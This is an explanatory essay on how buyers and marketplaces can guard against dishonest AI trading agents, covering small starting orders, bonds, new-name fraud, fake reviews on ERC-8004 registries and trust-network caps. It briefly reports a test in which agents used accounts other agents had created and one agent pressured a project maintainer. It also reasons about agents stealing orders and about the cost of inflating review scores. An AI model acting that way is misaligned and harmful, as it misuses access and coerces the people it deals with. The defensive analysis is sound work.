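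A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose 99 in 100 new suppliers are dishonest and would cheat on a $1 order. A buyer that tries 100 suppliers loses $99 and finds an honest one, and five $100 orders with that supplier make up the loss. If only one supplier in 1,000 were honest, a first order of ten cents would keep the cost of the search about the same. The buyer would then need more steps to reach $100 orders, because starting smaller doesn't let it raise its orders any faster.

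The argument holds only if the possible loss shrinks with the size of the order. If each dishonest supplier could also do $400 of damage, finding the one honest supplier in 100 would cost almost $40,000, and the buyer would need nearly 2,000 good $100 orders to recover it.

The buyer may also not want to keep to its schedule. After several good deliveries it is more confident, and an honest supplier would be glad to skip a few steps. But if a cheat expects the buyer to skip ahead, it again has a reason to wait for higher stakes before cheating. In his 1999 paper, Watson looked for arrangements that partners would not want to renegotiate, and only starting small passed his strictest test. The 2002 paper finds that good and bad partners reveal themselves quickly in the most efficient arrangements, unlike in the one that survives renegotiation. A firm might therefore gain by fixing the schedule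 in its buying agent's software, so that a supplier can't talk the agent into an exception.

The dataset order is closer to a later model in which only one side can cheat. In *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), a principal chooses the size of each project, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. These are economists' terms for what are here the buyer and the supplier. Agents differ in how much they gain from betrayal, and the principal can revise its plan at any point. The projects still start small and grow gradually to the maximum, whatever the mix of agents. The growth limit and the plateau condition above follow from this model when a theft is worth the full price of the order.

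Hua and Watson trace the idea partly to Joel Sobel's 1985 work. In his loan model, a lender decides how much to lend to a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy, and the loans grow gradually. An enemy can repay small loans to build credibility, then default on a larger one. In another of Sobel's models, chance sets the stakes in each round. A buyer's needs may also vary unpredictably, and one urgent $1,000 order in a run of $20 orders would undo a plan to raise the stakes gradually.

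### Trial orders when the doubt is about skill

Businesses were starting small with new suppliers long before AI agents existed. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) cites a survey by Egan and Mody of American firms that bought from developing countries. The buyers often began with a small order for a simple product, mainly to find out whether the supplier's manager and workers could meet their requirements.

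In Rauch and Watson's model, a firm pays to find a possible supplier. It can then invest in a large project at once, run a pilot or look for someone else. A more expensive pilot is more likely to reveal whether the large project would succeed. Pilots are useful for doubtful candidates, since the firm will reject clearly bad ones and invest immediately in clearly good ones. A pilot is also more attractive when the project is riskier.

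When the doubt is only about competence, the stakes can rise quickly. Suppose every new supplier is honest, but one in five can't handle a $1,000 job and would deliver something worthless. Ordering the full job from a stranger loses the buyer $40 on average. If a $50 trial order reliably shows who can do the work, the buyer makes $158 on average from the trial and the $1,000 order that follows a success. The buyer can go straight from $50 to $1,000 because an incompetent supplier can't choose to succeed on the small order and fail on the large one. But the trial has to resemble the large job, as Rauch and Watson point out.

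In one model, firms run pilots more often when new partners are hard to find, because a firm that can easily find another candidate loses more by waiting for a pilot to finish. Directories make new agents easy to find, which makes pilots less worthwhile, but a pilot that takes two minutes causes little delay. Pilots could therefore be either more or less worthwhile for agents than for firms.

Rauch and Watson also consider suppliers that might shirk. If other buyers start small with newcomers, a supplier that loses its current customer has to go through another slow start, so it has more reason to behave and the customer can monitor it less. Their model also implies that successful partnerships that began with a pilot should last at least as long as those that began big. This is because firms in the model use pilots for risky projects with high rewards and have less reason to abandon such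 a project once it works, so the result isn't evidence that pilots build loyalty.

### The price of going slowly

A slow ladder also holds back honest suppliers. Suppose the buyer needs 31 orders from one supplier and can use any order size up to $1,000. Honest suppliers fill every order, while dishonest ones have a *d* of 0.6 and steal when it benefits them most. The table shows the buyer's total profit or loss, assuming the buyer doesn't replace a supplier that cheats.

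| Plan | Honest supplier | Dishonest supplier | Average if 1 in 5 is dishonest | Average if 9 in 10 are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 from the first order | +$6,200 | −$1,000 | +$4,760 | −$280 |
| Start at $10 and double | +$5,054 | −$746 | +$3,894 | −$166 |
| Start at $10 and grow by 16% | +$1,232 | −$10 | +$984 | +$114 |

When one supplier in five is dishonest, the buyer earns about a fifth as much with the slow ladder as it would by trusting strangers with $1,000 straight away. A single $1,000 order to a stranger would lose $40 on average, but immediate trust is profitable here because each honest supplier fills 31 orders and each cheat steals only once. The slow ladder is the best of the three only when more than about 84% of newcomers are dishonest.

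The buyer may still have good reasons to raise the stakes slowly. It may be unable to absorb a $1,000 loss, or it may not expect to need 31 orders. A buyer that gives every stranger $1,000 will also soon attract a larger share of cheats. If the work comes in pieces, the buyer may not need to raise the stakes at all, since it can pay for 100 small tables one at a time and never risk more than $10.

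Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, studied the same trade-off in an experiment with 684 students in 48 sessions. A "sender" chose how much to trust a "receiver", who then either returned the trust or defaulted. In the baseline version, the choices paid these points in the first round:

| Sender's choice | Receiver returns trust (sender / receiver) | Receiver defaults (sender / receiver) |
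|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 32 / 22 | 20 / 42 |
| Medium trust | 44 / 36 | 12 / 72 |
| High trust | 56 / 42 | 0 / 80 |

A sender who chose no trust got 24 points and the receiver got 15. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. The receivers' points shrank by a third each round, which made the receivers less patient. One of the eight receivers in each session was a computer that always returned trust. Some sessions offered all levels of trust, while others offered only high trust or no trust.

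Kartal and colleagues calculate when a sender in an all-or-nothing session should choose high trust. Never trusting brings an average of 96 points over the four rounds a match is expected to last. High trust brings 224 points if the receiver always reciprocates. It brings 72 if the receiver defaults immediately, because the sender gets nothing in the first round and 24 in each of the other three. High trust is therefore worthwhile if at least 16% of receivers are trustworthy.

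The researchers scored each match from 0, for no trust, to 1, for full cooperation. In the baseline version, pairs averaged 0.46 when the choice was all or nothing and 0.33 when senders could build up gradually. Most senders in the all-or-nothing sessions took the risk, and enough receivers returned the trust to make the risk worthwhile. In two other versions, one with a larger loss from default and one with a smaller gain from cooperation, joint payoffs did not differ significantly between the all-or-nothing and gradual sessions.

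Gradual trust did better only in the harshest version, which combined the smaller gain with three computer receivers programmed always to default. Pairs averaged 0.13 with gradual trust and 0.01 without it, because many senders in the all-or-nothing sessions refused to trust anyone. Even there, gradual trust saved senders from losses but didn't earn them a profit, since they made about what they would have made by never trusting.

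In the baseline version, gradualism mainly reduced the receivers' payoffs, and the senders' payoffs did not differ significantly. A buyer that cares only about its own profit therefore has less reason to avoid a slow start than the joint scores suggest. A marketplace that wants both sides to do well has more reason to avoid one than such a buyer does.

Between 54% and 69% of senders opened with low trust when they could. Many receivers said afterwards they had returned low trust to pass for the honest computer and win more later. Receivers tended to return high trust less often when smaller amounts were available. Kartal and colleagues suggest that testing may signal distrust and discourage people who would have behaved well, or it may make people think more strategically.

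### The last order

A supplier that cares only about money will steal an order it knows is the last, whatever its record, because it has no future trade to lose. A buyer that expects this won't place the order, which makes the one before it the last. The same reasoning then applies to that order, and so on back to the first. Trade between two purely self-interested parties can unravel completely if both know when it will end.

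Kartal and colleagues note that parties who know when their dealings will end generally can't build up trust gradually, because each round leaves less future business to protect. They cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues with a fixed number of rounds, in which successful relationships between employers and workers started with high wages and high effort.

A buyer can avoid announcing its last order. It may also be able to wind down gradually, since the growth condition also applies to shrinking orders. Suppose a very patient supplier, with a *d* close to 1, knows that each order will be 25% smaller than the last. If it delivers a $1,000 order, it earns $300 and can still steal $750 next time, so it prefers waiting to stealing $1,000 now. After 16 cuts, the final order is about $10, which is all the supplier can steal. But the supplier has to believe that the buyer will place the remaining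 orders, and the buyer would rather skip the final one. The method also fails with an impatient supplier, since one with a *d* of 0.6 waits only if orders grow by at least 17%.

A supplier's principal might be about to close the business or replace the agent without the buyer knowing. The supplier's *d* can then drop to zero, even after hundreds of honest deliveries.

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how the total stake was split between the two games. Pairs earned most when about a third of the stake was in the first game and two-thirds in the second. In a game with a stake of *x*, each player got 3*x* if both cooperated and *x* if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4*x* and the other got nothing. Two purely selfish players would defect both times, but people often cooperate even when they know which game is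 the last, and some are willing to cooperate if they think their partner probably will too.

A small first game makes cooperation less risky and gives selfish players a reason to behave well until the second. If the first game is too small, however, players give up almost nothing by cooperating, so their cooperation reveals little. *Starting Small* (2016), a working paper by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, compares such a move to cheap talk. For the same reason, the dataset buyer would learn very little from a one-cent order.

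In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (2018), Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson let the players choose the split. Both partners proposed a split, and the computer picked one of the two at random. The researchers ran two sessions of 20 rounds and one of 40, each with 22 people who changed partners every round. They compared the results with the five original sessions, where the computer had set the split.

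The best split was almost the same as before, and people gradually learned to choose it. In the shorter sessions, an average of 36% of players put the larger stake second over the first six rounds, and 54% over the last six. In the longer session, the share rose from 45% to 64%. In the second half of the shorter sessions, pairs earned about 10% more than those in the original experiment, partly because the computer had often set poor splits. But even when the stakes were split fairly evenly, pairs earned about 19% more if a player had chosen the split. A sensible proposal may have reassured the partner, or cooperative people may have been more likely to make one.

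Raising the stakes from a third to two-thirds doubles them, which would encourage the supplier with a *d* of 0.6 to wait. The experiment is still a poor guide to how fast the stakes should rise on a long ladder, because it had only two steps and many of its players were willing to cooperate for reasons other than profit.

### Groups

A group can fail even when nobody cheats, if each member is afraid to commit before the others do. *Groups work better when stakes are gradually increased* (Binghamton University, 2019) describes a study by Maoliang Ye, Plamen Nikolov and colleagues that tested three schedules for group projects. Some groups faced steadily rising stakes, some faced high stakes throughout, and some had low stakes for the first half and then jumped to high ones. Groups with steadily rising stakes coordinated successfully nearly two-thirds of the time, two to four times as often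 as the others.

The third schedule is the most useful comparison for a buyer. Its groups also started small, yet they did much worse than the groups whose stakes rose step by step, which suggests that a large jump can undo the benefit of a careful start. But Ye and colleagues used a weakest-link game, where the result depends on whoever contributes least, so members mainly have to worry that somebody will hold back. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how to expose a supplier that profits from theft.

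### Would AI agents respond in the same way?

All of these experiments used people, so they don't show how AI agents would behave as the stakes rise. The growth condition assumes that the supplier weighs a theft now against a theft later. An agent instructed to maximise profit might do that more exactly than a student would, and steal on the first order at the buyer's cap. Another might deliver honestly at every order size because its developer trained it to, or act inconsistently. An agent's *d* could also come from its principal's instructions, so a single edit to them could make a patient agent impatient.

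It is also unclear whether AI agents have anything like the conscience that helped the players in the two-stage game. If they don't, an order known to be the last would be more dangerous with them than with people. But agents may not take offence at being tested, which would remove one possible drawback of gradualism that Kartal and colleagues identified.

Suppliers that run on the same model may also cheat at the same time, so a buyer that raises order sizes for ten of them at the same pace could lose ten $1,000 orders at once. If the buyer instead lets one supplier reach each new order size well before the rest, and that supplier steals a $1,000 order, the buyer loses only that order and learns that the other nine may cheat too.

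A buyer can't observe a supplier's *d*, but it can record the size of the order on which each cheat stole. If most thefts come on the first order, the ladder is exposing cheats while losses are small. If most come on orders at the cap, either the buyer is raising its orders too fast or the cheats are too patient for any practical ladder to expose. A lower cap would limit the buyer's losses in both cases.

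## What stops a cheat from returning under a new name?

A buyer that stops ordering from a supplier that stole $1,000 may meet it again the next day under a new name and not recognize it. Replacing a name that has a bad record with a new one is called whitewashing.

Cheats were returning under new names online long before AI agents existed. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper report about a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder to win sympathy in an internet chat group. When the group found her out, she took new stories to other support groups.

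Software makes it much easier for a cheat to return under a new name. A firm can copy an agent, rename the copy and put it on the market in minutes, with all its skills intact. A public registry doesn't prevent this. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that ERC-8004 gives each agent a lasting identifier within the system but does not tie that identifier to a person or company that anyone could hold responsible.

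### What a new name has to cost

Suppose every new supplier gets a first order of $10, and a new name costs $1. A cheat that takes the money and delivers nothing earns $9 per name. Software that did this once a minute would make $540 an hour for as long as it could find buyers.

If a new name cost $10, the profit would disappear. The cost could be an entry fee, a bond that the cheat forfeits, or the profit it loses by starting again with small orders. The cost has to be at least as much as a stranger can steal.

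A supplier that can do the work can also trade honestly and earn $3 on each $10 order. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang calculate how much a new identity must cost before such a supplier does better by trading honestly. The table applies their result to a long series of $10 orders. As before, a supplier with a higher *d* cares more about its next trade.

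| Price of a new name | Lowest *d* that keeps the supplier honest |
|---|---|
| $7 or less | No *d* is high enough |
| $8 | 0.875 |
| $9 | 0.78 |
| $10 or more | 0.7 |

Raising the entry price above $10 makes no further difference, because a cheat would rather leave with its last $10 than pay to return. The figure of 0.7 also applies to a supplier that can never come back. An entry price can therefore make a ban effective, but it can't deter a supplier that would steal even if the ban were permanent.

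Small first orders work as an entry cost too. Suppose names are free, but every new name starts at $10 and its orders double up to $1,000. Over eight orders, a supplier that works up to $1,000 orders, steals the first one and starts again makes $1,381, while one that stays at $1,000 and delivers makes $2,400. The *d* needed to keep a supplier honest at the top rises only from 0.7 to about 0.75. If strangers could start at $1,000, a supplier could steal $8,000 over eight orders.

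But small orders don't deter a cheat that can't clean data and only wants the first $10. If new names are free, it can return under a new one each time and take another $10.

### Why honest newcomers pay for cheats

Friedman and Resnick asked whether a community could avoid penalising newcomers when new names are free. In each round of their model, players meet in random pairs for a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full record attached to a name, but any player can take a new name and pass as a newcomer.

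If nobody could change names, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round, and behaving well would be in every player's interest. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and get the same trust as before.

Collective punishment, in which all players defect forever after a single defection, would in theory stop anyone from gaining by cheating, whatever name they used. But one malicious player or one typing mistake would end cooperation for good. Punishing for only a few rounds fails in a large population because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

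A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" can still work despite such mistakes. When a newcomer meets a veteran with a clean record, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats it. Otherwise, players in good standing cooperate with one another. A veteran that cheats another veteran has to start again as a newcomer and sometimes be cheated itself, so it has a reason to cooperate.

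Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where a few players make mistakes. Veterans must expect to score enough more than newcomers, on average, that players don't gain by cheating and starting over. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to take points from newcomers. When a veteran cheats a cooperative newcomer, the veteran gains 1 point and the newcomer loses 2, which opens a 3-point gap while lowering their combined score by only 1. When two newcomers cheat each other, their combined score falls by 2 points, and each ends up only 1 point behind the veterans.

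If a share *α* of players leaves each round, the dues reduce the community's total payoff by *α*/(2 − *α*) of what full cooperation would bring. That is 1% when 2% of players leave, about 5% when 10% leave, and 11% when 20% leave. The average player loses about half a point over its stay, so the loss per round is small for a player who stays fifty rounds and much larger for one who stays five.

Newcomers' dues can be milder than being cheated outright. Friedman and Resnick mention that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers trading cards from the game Magic had to send theirs first. A new dataset supplier could offer an introductory discount.

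By Friedman and Resnick's measure, a discount is better than starting with a small order, because the buyer gains what the supplier gives up. With a small order, both sides miss the profit from a larger one. But a discount does little to protect the buyer. If a supplier cuts its price from $100 to $70, the buyer can still lose $70.

### Fee, bond or slow start?

Some of these defenses cost an honest newcomer far more than others. Suppose a market wants to keep cheats from repeatedly stealing $1,000 orders. It could let new suppliers start with $1,000 orders after they pay a $1,000 fee or post a $1,000 bond, or it could start them at $10 and keep doubling the size of their orders. The table assumes that the supplier gets the bond back after a month and could otherwise have earned 5% a year on it.

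| Barrier | Cost to an honest supplier that fills 31 orders | Cost if it fills only one |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 entry fee | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 bond | About $4 | About $4 |
| Slow start | $1,719 | $297 |

With the slow start, the supplier makes $381 on its first seven orders instead of $2,100, and the buyer also earns less. A fee, by contrast, goes to somebody. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing fees among existing members, but warn that this could encourage people to stay just to collect the payments. A fee would also keep away a supplier that wants to fill only one order, because it would lose $700 overall.

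The bond is by far the cheapest option for an honest supplier that has $1,000 to spare. But it has to cover everything the supplier could steal at once. If ten buyers each pay $1,000 in advance, a $1,000 bond leaves $9,000 unprotected.

A bond also requires somebody to decide whether the supplier cheated. The buyer is a poor judge because it could accept a good dataset, call it worthless and claim the bond. The supplier is also a poor judge because it could call a worthless dataset good to keep the bond. Friedman and Resnick see it as an advantage of fees that they need no central authority to judge anyone's conduct.

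ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, gives a similar decision to an evaluator. The client's payment goes into escrow, where neither side can take it, until the evaluator releases it to the supplier or refunds it. The decision is fairly mechanical if the order specifies a test, such as whether the supplier removed 95% of the errors that the client planted in a table. If the order is vaguer, the evaluator may have to tell theft from poor work, and either side might bribe the evaluator.

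The evaluator's mistakes make bonds more expensive. If the evaluator catches only half of all thefts, a $1,000 bond costs a thief $500 on average, so the market needs a $2,000 bond to cancel out a $1,000 theft. If the evaluator also wrongly flags one honest delivery in a hundred as theft, the $2,000 bond costs an honest supplier an average of $20 per order, out of a profit of $300.

### Judging strangers by recent strangers

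A market could also raise its barriers to newcomers only when recent ones have behaved badly. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) tested this idea in simulations of file sharing, where the cheats are users who download files without providing any. Under its "Stranger Adaptive" rule, a user helps a stranger with a probability equal to the service recent strangers have provided divided by the service they have consumed. In the version tested, if strangers start out giving as much as they take and the next five only take, the chance of helping the sixth falls from 100% to about 45%.

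The simulations began with equal numbers of users who always shared, never shared, or shared with those who had been generous to others. Users could switch to whichever approach seemed to be doing better. Those who never shared changed their names after every transaction.

When the conditional sharers always helped strangers, cooperation collapsed. Always refusing strangers worked if users could see one another's records, but failed if they knew only about their own dealings, because hardly anyone helped first. The adaptive rule did much better without shared records. With them, it did as well as always refusing strangers until turnover reached about 10% of users after each transaction.

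A fixed level of generosity toward strangers is harder to get right. In one of Feldman and Chuang's models, players who share records can drive out whitewashers only if they help strangers less than half the time. Helping strangers so rarely also reduces the benefits of cooperation after the whitewashers have gone.

A buyer could use the same idea to set its opening limit. If one in fifty recent newcomers cheated, it might start the next one at $50, and if one in four did, at $5. Honest newcomers would then face a low limit only when many recent newcomers had cheated. The buyer would need to follow each group of newcomers for some time, since patient cheats look honest on their first orders.

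Under the rule, an honest newcomer that arrives just after a wave of thefts still gets a low limit because of what others did. A cheat could also raise the limit by first sending in several newcomers that behave well, although that would require it to do some honest work.

### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

Gatta and colleagues examine when the fear of losing its reputation keeps an agent honest, given that it can start again. In their model, each agent has a score and a measure of how much evidence supports it, and improving either brings in more business. Each period, the agent either works honestly or steals. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the business it handles and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its score later. If it steals, it takes a larger share of that business immediately. It then pays a restart cost and either starts again with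 very little reputation or keeps its old name with a damaged score.

A good reputation gives the agent more future income to lose, but it also gives it more to steal. In the simplest case, reputations change very slowly and there is no bond. The temptation to cheat then grows with reputation when

*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*).

Here *θ* is the share of its business that the agent can steal, *f* is the fee it earns on that business, and *β* plays the same role as *d*. The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. The dataset supplier can steal the whole payment and earns 30% of it by dealing honestly, so its temptation to cheat grows with its reputation if *β* is below 0.7.

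In most of their calculations, Gatta and colleagues let the agent steal 70% of its business and set the honest fee at 6%. Suppose that the most business an agent can attract is $1,000 per period, that a new name attracts $10, and that restarting costs $50. With *β* at 0.9, the formulas for slowly changing reputations give these values:

| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
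|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120 | $95 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 |
| $1,000, with a $100 bond | $570 | $555 |

The agent is honest while its business is small, but it gains more by stealing once that business passes about $446 per period. A buyer that relied on its record would see a steadily improving supplier until the theft. If *β* were 0.95, an honest future at $1,000 per period would be worth $1,200, and the agent would have no reason to steal.

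Reputation alone is therefore most likely to fail when an agent can steal much more than it earns honestly, cares little about the future, and can easily restart under a new name. The figures in the table are for a case where reputations barely change, so a thief that restarts stays small. Stealing would be worth more if the thief could rebuild its reputation and win back its customers within a day.

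The $100 bond is enough to prevent a $700 theft because the agent would lose its reputation as well as the bond. If the agent cared only about the current period, the bond would have to be about $608. The $100 bond lowers the value of staying honest by $30, since the agent could earn 3% per period on the money elsewhere.

A larger bond can make theft more tempting for an agent with a strong reputation if the locked money could earn a lot elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the slow-moving case and as long as honest work remains profitable, this never makes an agent steal that would otherwise have stayed honest. They leave open what happens when the bond costs more than the honest fee. A larger bond also leads an honest agent to spend less on quality, because extra business is worth less to it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents theft.

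The model also shows that whitewashing isn't always a cheat's best option. All else equal, an agent is more tempted to steal when it can keep part of its old reputation than when it has to start from nothing. A supplier whose long record keeps its reputation good even after dozens of thefts doesn't need a new name. A market that makes new names expensive should therefore also ensure that one proven theft ruins an agent's existing reputation.

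Gatta and colleagues derived these results from mathematics and computer calculations, using parameters they chose rather than measured in real agent markets. They assume that the agent maximises its profit and knows exactly what will follow a theft, and that every theft brings a penalty. The simple condition above becomes less reliable as reputations change faster. The model shows the direction of each factor's effect, but a marketplace can't use it to work out how large a bond to require.

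### Do these barriers protect incumbents?

A student who has built a good data-cleaning agent may not have $1,000 for a fee or a bond, while a large company would hardly notice the expense. Established suppliers can charge more if newcomers struggle to enter. Friedman and Resnick show that when players differ in wealth, a fee can exclude poor honest players and still be too low to deter rich cheats.

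Even without the barriers, the student wouldn't be on equal terms. If anyone can take a new name at will, buyers have good reason to distrust every stranger, and Friedman and Resnick's proof implies that newcomers will be at some disadvantage whatever convention the market adopts. But the proof justifies only as much disadvantage as it takes to stop cheats from returning, so a marketplace that puts newcomers at a greater disadvantage, perhaps because its established members prefer it, can't justify the excess as a defense against whitewashing.

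The damage may also be small overall. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) found that penalising all newcomers significantly harms a system's performance only when turnover is high. But AI agents might have very high turnover if firms create them for one job and then delete them. A loss that is small on average can also be serious if it falls on a few good suppliers that never get started.

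The size of the first order matters a lot to the student, because the barrier has to match what a stranger can steal. A market that limits everyone's first order to $10 needs only a $10 bond, and the student could then pay for larger bonds out of earnings from the early orders.

### Names that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick prefer to have a trusted intermediary give each person one permanent name for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a group of support forums, instead of requiring newcomers to pay dues. People can still use ordinary, replaceable names, but others are suspicious of those names. An honest person therefore chooses the permanent name to show that they won't disappear and come back as someone else.

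The name can still be a pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick describe the method with an envelope and carbon paper. A person writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real signature. The intermediary checks that the person hasn't already had a name for that arena, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which the person can show to others as proof. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same thing electronically, so the intermediary knows who has a permanent name but not which name it is. The intermediary might still guess the name by watching which new one appears soon after a request, so a cautious person would wait before using theirs.

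For AI agents, the permanent name would have to belong to the principal, because otherwise every copy of an agent could claim a new one. The intermediary would then need to recognise when two companies have the same owner, which is difficult if companies are cheap to set up. A cheat might also pay other people to request names for it.

If each marketplace issues its own names, a cheat banned from one can move to the next. Requiring each firm to use a single name in every marketplace would stop that, but it would also let outsiders connect all of the firm's dealings, including ones it has good reason to keep separate.

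Permanent names let a market be more forgiving. In Friedman and Resnick's model, one round of punishment is enough to deter cheating when players can't change their names, and a player that makes a mistake regains everyone's trust after that round. A $1,000 theft would require a much longer punishment, but an honest supplier that made a mistake could still regain trust.

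## How can a track record be faked, and what limits the damage?

A cheat can invent satisfied customers, for example by setting up a thousand buyer accounts and having each one report a good delivery. The dataset buyer then finds a supplier with an excellent reputation. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party controls many false identities. The name comes from a 2002 paper by John Douceur. A cheat that changes its name to escape a bad record starts with no record, but a Sybil attack can give it a good one within minutes. The false accounts can also post bad reviews of its competitors.

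Real buyers get things wrong too, but their mistakes tend to cancel out. If eleven honest buyers each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a supplier, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 1 in 3,400, and adding more honest buyers makes it smaller. But a cheat with twelve false accounts can outvote all eleven, so a large number of reviews is reassuring only if they come from different parties.

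AI agents may be able to use extra accounts without a person directing them. Anderson describes an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents used accounts that other agents had created, and an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project during testing.

### A public registry of reviews

ERC-8004, the open standard for looking up unfamiliar agents, has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing its services. The reputation registry lets other parties post scores for the agent. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as repeating an agent's work to see whether the result is the same.

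*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The researchers found no working validation registry on any of the three. In total, the identity registries held about 173,000 agents and the reputation registries about 155,000 reviews. Most registrations were placeholders, and only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

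The reputation registry's only rule against fake reviews is that an agent's owner and operators can't review it. But the rule applies to blockchain addresses, so an owner can post a review from a new one. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent.

A dishonest agent may not need to fake a track record, because it can buy one. Each ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and its reviews transfer with it.

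### Reviewers with the same funder

A new blockchain address needs some currency to pay its first fees, and the public ledger shows which address sent it. The researchers traced this first funding to its source and flagged reviewers who shared a source. If the same address had funded reviewers on two blockchains, the researchers treated those reviewers as one group.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
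|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |

These flags are suggestive, but the study gives no error rate for them. Two strangers who withdraw their first funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange could appear to have a common funder, and so could two customers of a company that gives new users a small starting balance. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchange wallets.

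The method can also miss real groups. A careful cheat could fund each reviewer from a different exchange account. The method also excludes smart contracts, which may hide other groups. One operator on Base, for example, used a contract to fund 80 reviewers. Each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 addresses made no transactions after that. The researchers identified this group in a separate analysis by tracing the contract's funding transactions back to the operator's address.

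Even when reviewers are linked, they may not be trying to boost anyone's score. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source funded 20 reviewers who wrote about three-quarters of all the reviews, and most of their scores were 70 out of 100. Someone trying to inflate their own rating would probably have given higher scores. The reviews could have come from an automated rating service, in which case the high figures for that blockchain are weak evidence of fraud.

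The evidence of inflated scores is better on Ethereum. When the researchers removed the flagged reviews, the median score fell by 11 points among agents that still had reviews. Flagged reviews also appeared on 81% of the rated agents with a working description and a listed service, compared with 26% of rated agents overall. A cheat would have most reason to promote agents like these, because buyers might hire them.

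The reviews would be poor evidence even if every flag were wrong. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of the reviews included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 94% of reviewers made no payments of the type x402 uses during the study period.

### The price of a better score

The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, and it accepts almost any number as a score because some users record things like revenue or response time. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, a single new review can move the average to any target *t* by giving a score of

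(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. One review with a score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Additional honest reviews don't prevent this, because the attacker can enter a more negative score.

A sensible buyer would ignore scores outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker then needs

*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect reviews to raise the average to *t*. An agent with 20 reviews averaging 80 would need 20 more to reach 90. At the median fee on Base of $0.0027 per review, they would cost about five cents. Most agents have so few reviews that one perfect score is typically enough to take them to 90. Using the median instead of the average would stop a single extreme score from doing much damage, but a cheat could still win by posting more reviews than the honest buyers.

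The study recommends that the registry require each review to refer to a real payment. This would exclude reviewers who never bought anything, but a cheat can buy from itself. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anduin* that money sent between a cheat's own addresses stays under its control, so the only cost is the transaction fee, which they put at 1.7 cents on average. A thousand false customers could therefore each make a genuine $100 payment to the cheat's supplier for about $17 in total, if the cheat reuses the same $100 for each purchase and recovering it costs nothing.

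ERC-8004 leaves much of this problem to its users. The standard warns that averaging everyone's reviews invites Sybil attacks, so its summary function requires buyers to name the reviewers to include. It assumes other services will emerge to rate the reviewers, but the study found no such services in place. A buyer that knows none of the reviewers has little basis for choosing among them.

### A cap that false identities can't raise

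A buyer can also assume that some identities are false and use a trust network to limit what they can take in total. Each link in the network has a capacity, which is the amount one agent is willing to risk on another. A buyer can deal with a stranger only if a path of links connects them, and the capacity of those links limits how much the buyer can pay.

Suppose the dataset buyer trusts a partner firm with $100, and the partner trusts a supplier with $20. The supplier is a cheat that controls 1,000 false identities and has connected them to one another with links of $1,000 each. The buyer wants to place a $100 order with one of these identities. Every path to it runs through the partner's $20 link to the supplier, so the network allows an order of at most $20.

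While that order is open, it uses the link's full $20 capacity, so the buyer can't place an order with any of the other 999 identities. If the cheat delivers nothing and the buyer reports it, the network permanently removes that capacity. The cheat has taken $20, but could have taken $20,000 if the buyer had given each identity its own $20 limit.

The maximum flow is the most that can pass through a network from one member to another. It can't exceed the total capacity of any set of links that separates the two. The honest agents' exposure to all the dishonest identities is therefore at most the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. Adding false identities, or links between them, doesn't raise this limit. But if a second honest firm gives the cheat a $20 link, the limit can rise to $40.

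The idea is older than AI agents. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) traces it through Ostra, which used limited credit between people to reduce unwanted messages, and SumUp, which limited the influence of fake votes. In 2011, Post, Shah and Mislove applied it to online marketplaces in a system called Bazaar. Bazaar compared the size of each proposed sale with the maximum flow between the buyer and the seller through the network of past transactions. It reserved capacity for the sale and removed that capacity if the buyer reported fraud.

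### AgentValve

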